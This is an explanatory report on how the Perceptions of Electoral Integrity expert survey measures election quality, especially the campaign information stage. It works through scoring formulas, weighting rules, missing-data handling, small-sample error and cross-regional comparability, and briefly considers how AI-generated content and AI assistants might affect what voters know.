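# Measuring the Integrity of Election Information as AI Content Spreads

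## What election quality means and where information comes in

Electoral integrity is the extent to which an election meets agreed standards or democratic principles at every stage, not only on polling day. Political scientists measure it mainly by surveying specialists on each country and combining their answers into scores. The Electoral Integrity Project, an academic group that began work in 2012, runs one of these surveys, the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity (PEI). About a month after each national election, the project asks scholars who know the country to judge the election, from the drafting of the laws to the handling of the results. By the end of 2024, PEI covered 643 elections in 170 countries.

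An election can go well at one stage and badly at another. Officials may count every ballot correctly after a campaign that left voters believing falsehoods about the candidates. Expert scores give some reason to worry about that combination. *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2025* (Garnett, James and Caal-Lam, 2025) gives the vote count an average of 69 out of 100 for elections in 2024, the highest of the eleven stages it scores. Campaign media averaged 48, or 45 with newer questions on disinformation and informed public debate included. Single elections can have wider gaps. Experts gave Poland's October 2023 parliamentary election 80 for the count and 36 for campaign media. The media score mostly measures balanced coverage and fair airtime, so it does not show what Polish voters believed.

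### From "free and fair" to the electoral cycle

Before the term "electoral integrity" came into use, people usually asked whether an election was "free and fair", which Schedler, in *Elections Without Democracy*, gives as the common phrase for elections that pass as democratic. People never agreed on what the two words cover. The ACE Project, an online encyclopaedia for people who run elections, uses "free" for the formalities, meaning that the authorities do not use violence or coercion against candidates and nobody physically restrains voters. *Free and fair elections* (Bishop and Hoeffler, 2016) separates the words by timing, using "free" for the rules and the run-up and "fair" for events on election day. Bishop and Hoeffler acknowledge that an election can hardly be fair if the campaign before it was not free, but they keep the distinction because it lets researchers study the two periods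 separately.

Bishop and Hoeffler listed 1,114 elections in 169 countries between 1975 and 2011 and judged most of them on ten yes-or-no variables. By this test, about 70% of elections in the first ten years were free and fair, compared with 45% in the last ten. The problems lay mainly in the run-up to the vote, which is a good reason to look beyond polling day. Some of the decline may not be real, since more observers were at work in the later years and left more reports of trouble for researchers to read. Bishop and Hoeffler also checked whether voters had received effective information about how and where to vote, and whether parties had access to the media and fair treatment on government-owned outlets. They did not check whether what voters heard was true, except that gross misrepresentation of the opposition counted against an election.

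In *The Concept of Electoral Integrity* (2014), political scientist Pippa Norris, founding director of the Electoral Integrity Project, calls "free and fair" a cliché that suits diplomats because it lets them avoid sharp criticism. Scholars need something they can measure, so Norris proposed applying agreed standards to every stage of an election, from the pre-electoral period and the campaign to polling day and the aftermath.

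That sequence is the electoral cycle, an idea that came out of foreign aid. According to the ACE Project's *The Electoral Cycle Approach*, specialists at the European Commission and at International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, devised it around 2005 while preparing a training course for aid officials. They thought earlier projects had gone wrong by assuming that short-term help around a single vote would be enough. The Commission and the UN Development Programme adopted the approach for their joint projects in April 2006. The cycle has pre-electoral, electoral and post-electoral periods but no fixed starting point, and the ACE Project's *Electoral Cycle* notes that some work, such as civic education, continues through all three. The Council of Europe puts the campaign in the pre-election period, whereas James and Garnett (2026), in *What is Electoral Integrity?*,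 put it in the electoral period.

PEI divides the cycle more finely, into eleven stages. The table shows how each stage relates to what voters know and gives the 2024 averages that Garnett and colleagues computed from the older set of questions.

| Stage | 2024 average (0–100) | Bearing on what voters know |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral laws | 57 | None directly |
| Electoral procedures | 66 | Includes whether information about voting procedures was widely available |
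| District boundaries | 60 | None directly |
| Voter registration | 58 | None directly |
| Party and candidate registration | 57 | Indirect: it limits whom voters can hear about |
| Campaign media | 48 | News coverage, airtime, social media and public debate |
| Campaign finance | 43 | Indirect: money pays for messages |
| Voting process | 65 | None directly |
| Vote count | 69 | None |
| Results | 66 | None before the vote |
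| Electoral authorities | 59 | Includes whether the authorities distributed information to citizens |

The information stage is the part of the election cycle in which voters learn about candidates, issues and how to vote. No single row matches this stage, so scoring it means combining items from three of them: campaign media, which is the core, and one question each from procedures and electoral authorities.

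### International standards or democratic principles

A definition of election quality that covers laws, campaigns and courts needs some source of authority for judging a campaign bad when nobody broke a law. James and Garnett argue that national law is inadequate because incumbents often use it to ban rivals or draw friendly districts. Public confidence is also inadequate because no group has an unbiased view of the whole electoral cycle, and asking people whether they trust an election does not establish what to look for.

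Norris based the standards for judging elections on international agreement in human rights treaties and conventions, rather than directly on any theory of democracy. This has a practical advantage, because a government that has signed a treaty cannot easily dismiss its contents as outside opinion.

The treaty standards do cover the information stage. In *General Comment 25* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted the article on voting and public affairs in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee wrote that voters should form their opinions independently, free of violence, inducement or "manipulative interference of any kind". It called for voter education campaigns, voting information in minority languages, and a press that can comment on public issues without censorship. It did not set a standard of accuracy. The closest it came was to ask that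 illiterate voters have "adequate information on which to base their choice". If a chatbot gives someone the wrong voting date by mistake, it is hard to say whether the standards apply, because nobody was censored and nobody meant to manipulate anyone.

James and Garnett, who now direct the project that Norris founded, start from democratic theory instead. Elections exist to give ordinary people power over their own lives and over those who govern them, and integrity is the set of principles that make this happen. James, in *What makes an election a good election?*, puts the four principles plainly:

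- Contestation: all groups, individuals and parties can compete in a fair environment.
- Participation: people take part widely and evenly across the whole population.
- Deliberation: debate follows evidence, seeks consensus and is free from hate and discrimination.
- Adjudication: the laws are fair, officials follow them, and there are clear ways to raise and settle complaints.

James and Garnett give two reasons not to rely on standards alone. First, international organisations produce the standards, so a shift in the balance of power there could change them, and someone who had nothing else to appeal to could not call the change a mistake. Second, rules become outdated. A cap on campaign spending becomes less effective when parties move their advertising to social media, where regulators find it harder to follow. James and Garnett argue that principles do not become outdated in this way,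 but they still consider standards indispensable for developing procedures and sharing knowledge.

*Does the World Agree About Standards of Electoral Integrity?* (Norris, 2013) found that expert indices of election quality correlate strongly with one another, and that public and expert judgments also correlate. Norris took this as a sign that people across the world have absorbed shared norms. That doesn't necessarily follow, because two people can agree that one country's elections are better than another's without agreeing why. Followers of James and Garnett would probably produce much the same ranking.

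The main weakness of the principles is that people dispute what democracy is. James and Garnett hold what they call a maximalist conception. The political scientist Adam Przeworski has defended a minimal one, in which it is enough that democracy "keeps us from killing each other". For a minimalist, ill-informed voters are regrettable, but an election succeeds if the losers leave office. So how much the information stage counts, if at all, depends on the foundation chosen. James and Garnett define deliberation in a way that makes accurate information part of election quality. The treaties protect the freedom to inform and to be informed, and a minimalist may require neither.

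The standards can also be hard to apply in practice because observers need an invitation. In September 2026, ODIHR (2026), the election-observing office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, publicly regretted that it had not been invited to observe the US midterm elections. This limits observer missions more than the standards, since a scholar can assess a country against a treaty without visiting it.

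### Three meanings of a sound information environment

An information environment consists of the channels through which a public gets its information, the content they carry and the people who use them. People who call one sound, or who speak of "information integrity", may mean that few falsehoods circulate, that voters can find accurate information such as a candidate's record or a polling station's opening hours, or that citizens and candidates debate the main issues with some knowledge of the facts. PEI covers all three, and Garnett and colleagues group its questions about disinformation on social media, balanced news and informed public deliberation under the principle of deliberation.

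They can move in opposite directions, as they did in Mauritius. Shortly before the legislative election of November 2024, someone leaked private phone conversations between journalists, politicians and police on social media. The communications regulator cited national security and ordered a ban on social media from 1 to 11 November, which would have run past the vote. The opposition and civil society protested, and the authorities reversed the decision before election day.

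If the ban had held, false posts on the blocked platforms would have fallen to almost nothing, and a monitor who counted only falsehoods would have reported a great improvement. But voters would also have lost a source of accurate information, including the recordings themselves, and a place to argue about them, so the ban was plainly harmful when judged by access to information or by debate.

Falsehoods are hard to count even without a ban. International IDEA's *Safeguarding Democracy* reports that during Ghana's 2024 election, people passed off old news articles and images as current. The articles came from legitimate sources, which made the deception harder to detect. A fact-checker who examined each article on its own might have found nothing wrong with it.

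### Index, validity and reliability

An item is a single question or statement in a survey, and an index is one number that researchers compute from many items or indicators. An index makes comparison easy but leaves out much of the detail. PEI's main overall score averages the four principles, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Poland's 2023 election scored 59 overall despite scoring 36 for campaign media. James and Garnett wrote of the 2024 elections that elections are "only as strong as their weakest part". If that is right, the average can mislead when read by itself.

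A measure is valid if it captures what it is said to measure, and reliable if repeated or parallel measurements give the same answer. It can be one without the other. If two teams separately count false posts about an election using the same instructions and reach nearly the same total, their count is reliable. It may still not be a valid measure of whether voters had the facts they needed, as the Mauritian ban would have shown. Conversely, a survey item on informed public debate covers the right subject but may be unreliable, because five experts who watched the same campaign may give five different answers.

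Strong correlations like those Norris found are therefore better evidence that the indices are reliable than that they are valid. Indices that rank countries similarly may all miss the same thing, particularly if it is new.

### Where AI enters

One way AI enters the information stage is by generating campaign text, images, audio and video, which parties, their supporters or foreign governments then spread. International IDEA studied seven countries that voted in 2024 (Bangladesh, Ghana, Indonesia, Mexico, Mongolia, Pakistan and South Africa) and warned that generative AI lets malign actors fabricate material at scale. It also noted that translation tools can widen access, political newcomers can reach citizens through new channels, and oversight bodies can use AI to find and flag harmful content. More AI-generated content might therefore mean more falsehoods, better access to accurate information,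 or both. Misleading content can also be made without AI, as the recycled articles in Ghana were by copying an old page, so counting AI-generated items is different from counting misleading ones.

Voters also consult AI directly. Someone who asks an AI assistant which party would cut taxes, or whether a passport is enough to vote with, may act on the answer at the polling station. Existing instruments capture these answers less easily than public broadcasts. A scholar filling in a questionnaire a month later can remember a television bulletin or look it up, but an assistant's answer appears on one person's screen, and the next person to ask may get a different one. PEI's question about disinformation concerns what spread on social media, so it could miss a wrong answer that stayed in a private conversation.

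## How the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity index is built

Poland elected a new parliament on 15 October 2023. In the weeks that followed, the Electoral Integrity Project asked scholars of Polish politics to judge the election, and 17 of them filled in its questionnaire. Poland's scores of 36 for campaign media, 80 for the vote count and 59 overall come entirely from those 17 sets of answers. To turn the answers into scores, the project had to decide which questions to ask, what to do about blanks and how much each answer should count. It changed some of these decisions in 2023, so comparing scores from before and after that year requires care.

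### The experts and the questionnaire

The PEI project defines an expert as a political scientist, or another social scientist in a related discipline, who has demonstrated knowledge of the country's electoral process. Garnett and colleagues list publications, membership of a relevant research group or network, and a university job as examples of evidence of that knowledge. The project aims to find at least forty experts for each election, "where possible", and invites scholars based both in the country and abroad. A fact-checker who had spent the campaign tracing false posts would probably not qualify without some academic record.

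The index's makers survey experts about a month after the vote, while the experts still remember the campaign and before later events can influence their judgment. This also leaves time for the protests and court challenges that the questions on results cover.

The survey is online and anonymous. It usually takes about ten minutes, according to the Electoral Integrity Project's *The Perceptions of Electoral Integrity questionnaire*. Experts rate short statements about the election on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or choose "don't know" or "not applicable". The survey also asks about their age, sex, location and familiarity with the election. The original version had 49 core statements, so even before counting those other questions, an expert who finishes in ten minutes spends about twelve seconds on each statement, which is enough time to record an existing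 impression but not to look anything up.

Some statements are close to plain fact, such as "Postal ballots were available", while others are broad verdicts, such as "Rich people buy elections". The makers deliberately included some statements that describe good practice and some that describe faults. Survey designers often do this because some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and mixing the two partly cancels out the effect of that habit.

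The project also adds sets of questions on a topic of current concern, which do not count toward the overall index. In 2018 the topic was campaign media. *Electoral Integrity Worldwide* (Norris and Grömping, 2019) describes questions on fake news, partisan media, foreign meddling and media monitoring.

### Turning answers into points

Each answer becomes a number from 1 to 5. For a statement that describes good practice, "strongly agree" is 5. For a statement that describes a fault, the project reverses the scale. An expert who strongly agrees that "TV news favored the governing party" therefore contributes a 1, the worst score. If *a* is the answer as given, the recoded score *s* is:

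- s = a, for a statement about good practice
- s = 6 − a, for a statement about a fault

The project then stretches the results onto a scale from 0 to 100. The annual reports call this step standardising to 100 points and do not print the formula, but the published scores show how it must work. Syria's electoral laws scored 0 in 2024. If the project had simply divided each total by the highest possible total, the lowest score anyone could get would be 20, since the worst answer is 1 out of 5. So it must also subtract the minimum:

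score = 100 × (average of s − 1) / 4

An average of 3, the middle answer, becomes a score of 50. Syria scored 0 on electoral laws, which means that every expert who answered those questions chose the worst option each time. Uruguay scored 100 on district boundaries in 2024, when nine experts took part.

### Blank answers

Many experts do not know, for example, whether some ineligible people were on the electoral register. Until 2022 the project filled such gaps by multiple imputation. A statistical model estimated each blank from the answers to the other questions about the same stage, and repeated the process until it had a full set. Garnett, James and Caal-Lam dropped this method in *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2024* because of growing concern about the reliability of the imputed data.

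They replaced it with mean substitution, which fills each blank with the average of the answers that were given. The reports do not state explicitly whose answers are averaged, but they note that the method may inflate agreement among experts and cannot work when every expert skipped the question. Both remarks suggest that the average is taken over the other experts on the same election. Suppose three experts answer 1, 3 and 5 and two leave the question blank. The two blanks become 3s, so the average stays at 3, but the five experts now appear to agree more than the three who answered.

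When nobody answers a question, the project leaves the item missing, and any additive index that uses the item is missing too. This affects some of the elections the project highlights. Garnett and colleagues present Mauritius in 2024 as one of two notable cases of improvement, but it had three respondents and has no score for campaign finance or results, and no additive index. Lithuania's presidential election, among the five best of 2024, also has no additive index. Both countries have an overall score only because the newer concept index, described below, skips missing items.

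The gaps can also produce misleading scores. For Iran's 2024 presidential election, Garnett and colleagues report 63 on the older additive index, 27 on the newer one and 21 on the concept index. Iran's scores for the eleven stages, weighted by the number of questions in each, average about 28, so the 63 cannot be a fair summary of them. Three experts answered, and the 63 is probably the score of the only one who completed every question. If the other two were near 10, the three would average about 28. The project publishes each index with and without substitution, and variable names ending in "_m" mark the substituted versions, so anyone who downloads the data should check which version a column holds.

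### The 2023 revision

The project tested the survey on elections in twenty countries in the second half of 2012, its first year. The survey then kept the same 49 items and eleven stages for a decade. The project revised it for release 10.0, which covered elections held in 2023, to measure whether elections empower citizens, in line with the four principles of James and Garnett. The original design had measured elections against international standards.

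The makers of the index removed two items, one on whether postal ballots were available and one on whether some form of internet voting was. QoG's *Perception of Electoral Integrity Index*, a data page from the University of Gothenburg, repeats their explanation that countries offer many kinds of convenience voting and that neither of these two is essential to integrity. The change was sensible because, under the old index, a country that offered neither could lose about four points out of 100 however well it ran the election.

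The new items cover topics such as whether all votes held equal weight, whether candidates faced violence or hate, and whether voters were turned away for lack of identification. Two of them are in the campaign media stage, one on disinformation or misinformation on social media and the other on informed public deliberation about key issues. The project also changed "newspapers" to "the media" in an old item on providing balanced election news.

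The 2024 report is inconsistent about how many questions the project added. It announces 13 new ones, but its table marks 14 as new. The table also includes "Voters were bribed", which is not marked as new but is not among the original 49. Counting that question gives 15, which fits the total (49 − 2 + 15 = 62).

The 2025 report adds another inconsistency. In its bar chart of stage averages, Garnett and colleagues label the two sets of bars "42-Question" and "64-Question", but their technical notes describe indices of 47 and 62 variables. The technical notes are right. The 2024 report labels the same kind of chart 47 and 62, and QoG also gives 47 for the older index. The 64 is easy to explain, because the questionnaire table still lists two abandoned items and so has 64 rows. The 42 may come from the concept index, which uses 42 distinct questions, although that index is not part of the chart.

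### Two rules for the overall score

The additive index treats every question alike. For each expert, with *n* questions and recoded scores s₁ to sₙ:

A = 100 × [(s₁ − 1) + (s₂ − 1) + … + (sₙ − 1)] / (4 × n)

Here *n* is 47 for the version that goes back to 2012 and 62 for the version that starts in 2023. The election's score is the average of A across its experts. A stage with more questions counts for more. In the older version, each question carries 1/47 of the total, or about 2%. The voting process has six questions and district boundaries have three, so voting has twice the weight, although no one argued that it was twice as important.

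The concept index starts from the four principles:

C = (Contestation + Participation + Deliberation + Adjudication) / 4

Each principle is an average of broad indicators, each broad indicator is an average of narrower ones, and each narrow indicator is an average of one or more survey questions. The weight of a single question depends on how much company it has at each level:

weight = 1 / (4 × a × b × c)

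where *a* is the number of broad indicators in the principle, *b* the number of narrow indicators in that broad one, and *c* the number of questions in that narrow one. For Poland in 2023 the principles came out at 56 for contestation, 66 for participation, 51 for deliberation and 64 for adjudication, which average 59. The same 17 experts gave Poland 62 on the 47-item index and 64 on the 62-item index.

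The weights of individual questions vary widely. "Voters were offered a genuine choice at the ballot box" is the only question in one of the three broad indicators under deliberation, so its weight is 1/(4 × 3), or 1/12 of the index. "Some citizens were not listed in the register" is one of three questions in one of two narrow indicators, within one of the five broad indicators under participation, so its weight is 1/(4 × 5 × 2 × 3), or 1/120. A problem with choice on the ballot therefore moves the score ten times as far as an equally bad problem with missing names on the register. The additive index weights the two questions equally.

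Neither rule is neutral. Weighting questions equally gives more weight to topics with more questions, while weighting principles equally makes the result depend on how the framework is divided. The second rule has the advantage that someone has argued for the four principles. No comparable argument supports the weights below that level, which depend on how many questions happen to fall under each heading.

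The concept index also leaves out 20 of the 62 questions. The omitted questions include whether officials counted the votes fairly, whether the ballot boxes were secure, and both questions on information about voting. A dishonest count can still lower the score, but less directly, through the questions on fraud, legality and observers. Mozambique's 2024 election received 14 for the vote count and 3 for the electoral authorities. It scored 24 on the 62-item additive index and 29 on the concept index.

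In the 2024 report, Garnett and colleagues recommend the concept index for comparing countries, with mean substitution for the overall score and without it for the four principles. When a question is missing altogether, the concept index averages the ones that remain, so they can calculate concept scores back to 2012 even though 11 of the 42 questions date from 2023. This changes what the score measures. Without the 11 newer questions, the broad indicator for the quality of debate is empty, and deliberation rests on three questions about balanced news, television bias and genuine choice. The question on choice therefore makes up half of the deliberation score for every election before 2023. Garnett and colleagues advise some caution about trends over time because of the new questions.

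The revision changed some published scores considerably even where the experts were the same and had answered no new questions. *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2023* (Garnett, James and colleagues, 2023), the last release under the old method, gave Kenya's August 2022 election 56 and Malta's March 2022 election 60. On the concept index in the 2025 report, Kenya has 63 and Malta 56. Both reports had five respondents for Kenya and eight for Malta.

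### Coverage and response rates

Release 11.0, from July 2025, contains 5,605 expert assessments of 643 elections held between July 2012 and December 2024. It covers 170 of 194 independent states. The project excludes ten microstates with fewer than 100,000 people, four countries whose laws provide for no direct election to the lower house, three that provide for one but have not held it in the last 30 years, and two, North Korea and Cuba, where only the ruling party's candidates can stand. Five more countries, including Libya and Yemen, are not covered yet.

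For 2024, the index added 57 elections in 54 countries and 375 completed responses, with a response rate of 10%. The response rate was much higher in the early years, with 1,059 responses to 3,733 invitations (28%) in the 2014 release. The last column of the table is estimated from the published response rate, except in the first row.

| Elections held | New elections | Responses | Response rate | Responses per election | Invitations per election |
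|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to June 2014 | 95 | 1,059 | 28% | 11.1 | 39 |
| 2022 | 49 | 258 | 11% | 5.3 | about 48 |
| 2023 | 42 | 276 | 13% | 6.6 | about 51 |
| 2024 | 57 | 375 | 10% | 6.6 | about 66 |

The project seems to be sending more invitations per election and getting fewer responses. Garnett, James and Caal-Lam (2025), in *Perceptions of Electoral Integrity, (PEI-11.0)*, give a figure of approximately 40 invitations per election, which fits the early years better than 2024. Based on the totals in Norris and Grömping, the survey averaged 11.5 responses per election through the end of 2018. The average for elections added since then is below six.

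These are averages, and the number of responses varies widely between elections. The 2024 US presidential election drew 31 responses and Mexico's drew 21. Lithuania, Senegal, Chad and the Solomon Islands had two each, so their scores have a large margin of error, including the score that put Lithuania in the 2024 top five. A low response rate could also bias the scores. If the scholars who answer are angrier about an election than those who don't, its score will be too low even with many respondents, and readers can't check for this from the published totals.

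The 2023 report gives 4,722 assessments of 497 elections in its opening summary but 4,981 assessments of 546 elections in its technical appendix, so it is safer to take figures from the dataset than from the report's text.

PEI has no scores yet for elections held in 2025. The Electoral Integrity Project's *Perceptions of Electoral Integrity* lists every release, and 11.0 is the newest. *Review of the 2025 Year of Elections*, which the project worked on with International IDEA, came out on 13 October 2026. It has a chapter on the information environment around elections, but its contents list no PEI scores. The project once aimed for a release every six months, and it published two global releases in most years from 2014 to 2018. It published none in 2020 or 2021 and, apart from 2023, one a year since. The delay is not new, as scores for Taiwan's January 2024 election took about eighteen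 months to appear.

### The stages that score lowest

Campaign finance and campaign media are the two weakest stages in every set of averages below. The vote count is the strongest, though in 2022 it tied with procedures and results for first. The first two columns of averages use the old imputed index, as reported by Norris and Grömping for 2012 to 2018 and by Garnett and colleagues for 2022. The next two use the 47 items kept in the revision, and the last uses all 62 items.

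| Stage | Questions (kept + added) | 2012–2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2024, all 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral laws | 3 + 4 | 53 | 58 | 51 | 57 | 58 |
| Electoral procedures | 4 + 0 | 64 | 73 | 62 | 66 | 66 |
| District boundaries | 3 + 0 | 54 | 60 | 57 | 60 | 60 |
| Voter registration | 3 + 1 | 50 | 58 | 53 | 58 | 57 |
| Party and candidate registration | 5 + 2 | 57 | 63 | 55 | 57 | 56 |
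| Campaign media | 5 + 2 | 47 | 53 | 44 | 48 | 45 |
| Campaign finance | 5 + 1 | 37 | 47 | 38 | 43 | 45 |
| Voting process | 6 + 3 | 53 | 59 | 62 | 65 | 52 |
| Vote count | 5 + 0 | 68 | 73 | 66 | 69 | 69 |
| Results | 4 + 1 | 64 | 73 | 64 | 66 | 64 |
| Electoral authorities | 4 + 1 | 60 | 68 | 56 | 59 | 62 |

The rise in 2022 and the drop in 2023 are weak evidence about elections in general, because different countries vote each year and the method changed in between. The order of the stages is more stable. It persisted when the project changed its questions and how it treats blanks, and when the mix of countries changed several times, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one year's sample.

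The voting process is the exception. On the questions kept from before the revision, it averaged 65 in 2024, one of the higher scores among the stages. Three added questions lowered its average to 52, the third lowest. The drop reflects the new questions rather than worse voting. One of them asks about wide gaps in turnout between population groups, which most countries have.

The same reasoning applies to the 21-point gap between campaign media and the vote count in 2024, measured on the older questions. The count questions cover secure boxes, prompt results, fair counting and access for observers, and in an established democracy an expert can give all five the best answer without much thought. People less often agree strongly that journalists covered an election fairly. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the media statements are harder to agree with strongly, so comparing media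 scores between countries is safer than comparing one country's media score with its count score.

The global pattern does not hold in every country. In Mozambique in 2024, campaign media scored 41 and the vote count scored 14. In Ghana, which voted two months later, campaign media scored 75, close to the 77 for the vote count, while campaign finance scored 15.

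## Whether experts use the same scale

Ghana scored 34 points higher than Mozambique on campaign media in 2024. This is evidence of a better campaign only if scholars of Ghana and scholars of Mozambique mean roughly the same thing when they choose "agree", and few scholars know both countries well enough to rate both. The gap could also come from different standards between the two groups, or from chance, because so few people answer.

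### Disagreement about one election

Martínez i Coma and van Ham (2015), in *Can experts judge elections?*, looked for bias in PEI's earliest data. They had answers from more than 800 experts on 66 presidential and parliamentary elections held in 2012 and 2013, in countries as different as Norway and Angola. Nobody has a true score against which to check an expert, so they measured how far the experts on each election differed and looked for the causes. They tested three possible sources of bias:

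- The object: electoral integrity is a broad idea, and one expert may think mainly of media bias while another thinks of violence.
- The experts: some know more than others, and some have stronger political views.
- The context: the election itself, or the country where an expert lives, may influence the standard the expert applies.

Experts agreed more on factual questions than on evaluative ones, and more about election day than about the period before it. They disagreed more when a matter was technical or the information might not be public. *How seriously should we take the opinions of academics and experts*, a summary for general readers, gives voter registration and campaign finance as examples.

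Experts' strong ideological preferences affected how much they disagreed, and their knowledge did not. But Martínez i Coma and van Ham measured knowledge by age and by the number of questions an expert answered, and an expert who answers every question may be confident rather than well informed.

The summary gives ideological polarisation as the only contextual factor that seemed to matter, but the paper's abstract also reports that experts disagreed more about elections of lower integrity. If the abstract is right, scores are least certain for the lowest-integrity elections, which most need monitoring.

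These results are discouraging for measuring the information stage, because campaigns happen before election day and most questions about them ask for a judgment. PEI's newer questions on disinformation and informed public debate were added too late to be included in this test. They ask for broad judgments about far more posts and conversations than any one expert has seen, so they probably produce more disagreement than a question about whether voters could use postal ballots.

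Agreement among experts is evidence of reliability, but experts who all followed the campaign through the same two newspapers might agree closely and all be wrong. Because the test compares experts only within the same election, it also can't show whether specialists on one part of the world are stricter than specialists on another.

### The same answer in different regions

A question has measurement invariance when two experts who see the same quality in an election give the same answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test for it with a simple model of how an answer comes about:

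answer = baseline + slope × perceived quality + error

Statisticians call the baseline the intercept and the slope the loading. If the slope is the same in every group, a one-unit improvement raises the answer by the same amount in each, and the question has metric invariance. If the baseline is also the same, the question has scalar invariance, and only then can researchers compare the groups' averages.

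Suppose experts in two regions judge elections of identical quality, set at 2. The slope is 1 in both regions, but the baseline is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so experts answer 3 in the first and 2.5 in the second. An improvement would raise ratings by the same amount in both regions, yet in the second region equally good elections look half a point worse on the five-point scale, or 12.5 points worse out of 100.

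Castanho Silva and Littvay (2019), in *Comparative Research is Harder Than We Thought*, applied this test to PEI data from before 2017, grouping the experts first by five continents and then by nine regions. They corrected the answers beforehand with PEI's anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. Since every expert rates the same cases, differences in the ratings should show who is strict and who is lenient.

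They then fitted the model to each stage three times, first with separate baselines and slopes for each region, then with shared slopes, and finally with shared slopes and baselines. If requiring regions to share a value makes the fit much worse, the regions probably differ on that value.

No stage came close to passing the third version, so on this evidence the average scores of countries in different regions can't be directly compared on any of the eleven stages. The table gives results for six stages in the second, less demanding version, with nine regions. A low p-value means that forcing the slopes to be equal made the fit significantly worse. RMSEA and CFI are common measures of model fit.

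| Stage | p-value | RMSEA (good below 0.05) | CFI (good above 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| District boundaries | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Voter registration | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Electoral authorities | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Campaign media | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Campaign finance | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Vote count | below 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The vote count has the worst fit of all eleven stages, although it usually gets the highest scores. Campaign media also fails, and its fit was below the recommended level even before Castanho Silva and Littvay forced the slopes to be equal. The five media questions therefore do not behave like measures of a single quality, even without comparing regions. That is plausible, since a country can have balanced newspapers and a state broadcaster that favours the government.

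A second method, called alignment, lets a few questions or regions differ and looks for the solution with the least difference overall. It showed that many of the problems came from particular questions and regions. Among the question topics, voter registration had the fewest problems, and among the regions, Western Europe had the most. Castanho Silva and Littvay suggest that specialists on Western Europe may define improper conduct differently.

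Castanho Silva and Littvay also estimated that, for district boundaries of identical quality, a European expert would answer one of the questions 0.21 standard deviations below experts elsewhere. On whether anyone cast fraudulent votes, experts on Africa would answer 0.42 standard deviations below the others about the same election. If answers to that question have a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, the African shift lowers the question's score by about 10 points out of 100, but the 47-item index by only 0.2 points. The effect on an overall score therefore depends on how many questions shift in the same direction. They think the shifts add up to substantively different evaluations.

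Ghana and Mozambique fall into different groups when the test uses nine regions. A 10-point shift would not explain a 34-point gap, so different standards alone probably did not produce that gap. A gap of five or ten points between countries in different regions would be much harder to interpret.

Recruiting more experts would not solve the problem, because an error that all specialists on a region share does not cancel out in a larger sample. Castanho Silva and Littvay advise researchers to drop the offending questions or regions, and to test new questions on international groups of graduate students before asking experts. They praise PEI for asking several questions about each stage and including vignettes, which made this form of their test possible. Their method treats the five answer options as evenly spaced numbers, as PEI does when it adds up the answers.

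### National and foreign experts

PEI invites scholars from inside and outside each country, and the two groups may judge differently. *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (Bush and Platas, 2024) surveyed 118 specialists on Uganda with the 25 questions that Freedom House, a US organisation, uses to score political rights and civil liberties. The Ugandan experts rated the country about 11 points higher out of 100 than the foreign experts did. If PEI's national experts rated a country that much higher than its foreign experts, raising the share of nationals from 30% to 70% between two elections would raise the score by more than four points, even if the elections were the same.

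Bush and Platas then compared nationals with other experts on 71 questions from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project whose experts rate political institutions in 182 countries. Nationals were more positive on 43 questions, more negative on 14 and no different on 14. On elections, they were more positive on 11 of 12 questions. The gap was less consistent on topics closer to the information stage. On six media questions, nationals were more positive on one, more negative on one and no different on four. On seven questions about political deliberation, they were more positive on four and more negative on three. These are counts of statistically significant differences, so they do not show how large each one was.

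V-Dem's own staff report the opposite tendency. In *V-Dem Methodology v16*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) write that domestic experts are harsher, and that country of origin is the only personal trait that consistently predicts an expert's ratings. The mix of countries may explain part of the conflict. In Bush and Platas's analysis of overall democracy ratings, nationals were more favourable than foreigners in wealthy countries and somewhat less favourable in poor ones. The safest assumption is that nationality can affect ratings, but that nobody can predict the direction for a given country.

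### What few respondents cost

The errors described so far would remain even if hundreds of experts answered. PEI also has ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more people answer, and elections in 2024 averaged fewer than seven respondents. The usual 95% interval around an average extends in each direction by:

t × s / √n

Here *n* is the number of experts, *s* is the standard deviation of their scores, and *t* is a multiplier that is larger when *n* is small. The table assumes *s* is 20 points, which is about the standard deviation if seven experts gave scores of 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90.

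| Experts | Example | t | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lithuania, 2024 | 12.71 | ±180, wider than the scale |
| 3 | Mauritius, 2024 | 4.30 | ±50 |
| 7 | A typical election in 2024 | 2.45 | ±18 |
| 17 | Poland, 2023 | 2.12 | ±10 |
| 31 | United States, 2024 | 2.04 | ±7 |
| 40 | PEI's recruitment goal, if all forty answered | 2.02 | ±6 |

The calculation assumes that the experts are a random sample of qualified scholars who answered independently, and that their scores follow a bell curve. The spread of 20 points is an illustration, and with a spread of 10 every interval would be half as wide. Scores for campaign media, which average only a few questions, probably vary more between experts than overall scores, which average dozens.

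The interval for seven respondents stays wide even after allowing for the small pool of specialists in most countries. If the 66 or so scholars whom PEI invited for an average election in 2024 were all the specialists, the interval would still be about 17.6 points in each direction. It also doesn't account for any bias in who chooses to answer.

Comparing two elections is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. With seven experts each and the same spread, two elections' scores have to differ by about 23 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual level. The gap between Ghana's and Mozambique's media scores would be significant if each country had seven respondents.

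PEI would usually fail to detect a 10-point fall in a country's media score from one election to the next. To have a four-in-five chance, it would need about 64 experts for each election, more than twice as many as answered for the United States in 2024. It would need fewer if the same experts rated both elections, since a strict expert would presumably be strict both times.

### V-Dem's measurement model

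V-Dem works with even fewer experts per country. It aims for at least five on each question, and Coppedge and colleagues report an average of 5.1 per country and survey topic in the March 2026 release. But its experts rate a country over many years, which gives the project more data on how each one uses the scale. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how V-Dem uses this information. The method adapts item response theory, which testing specialists use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

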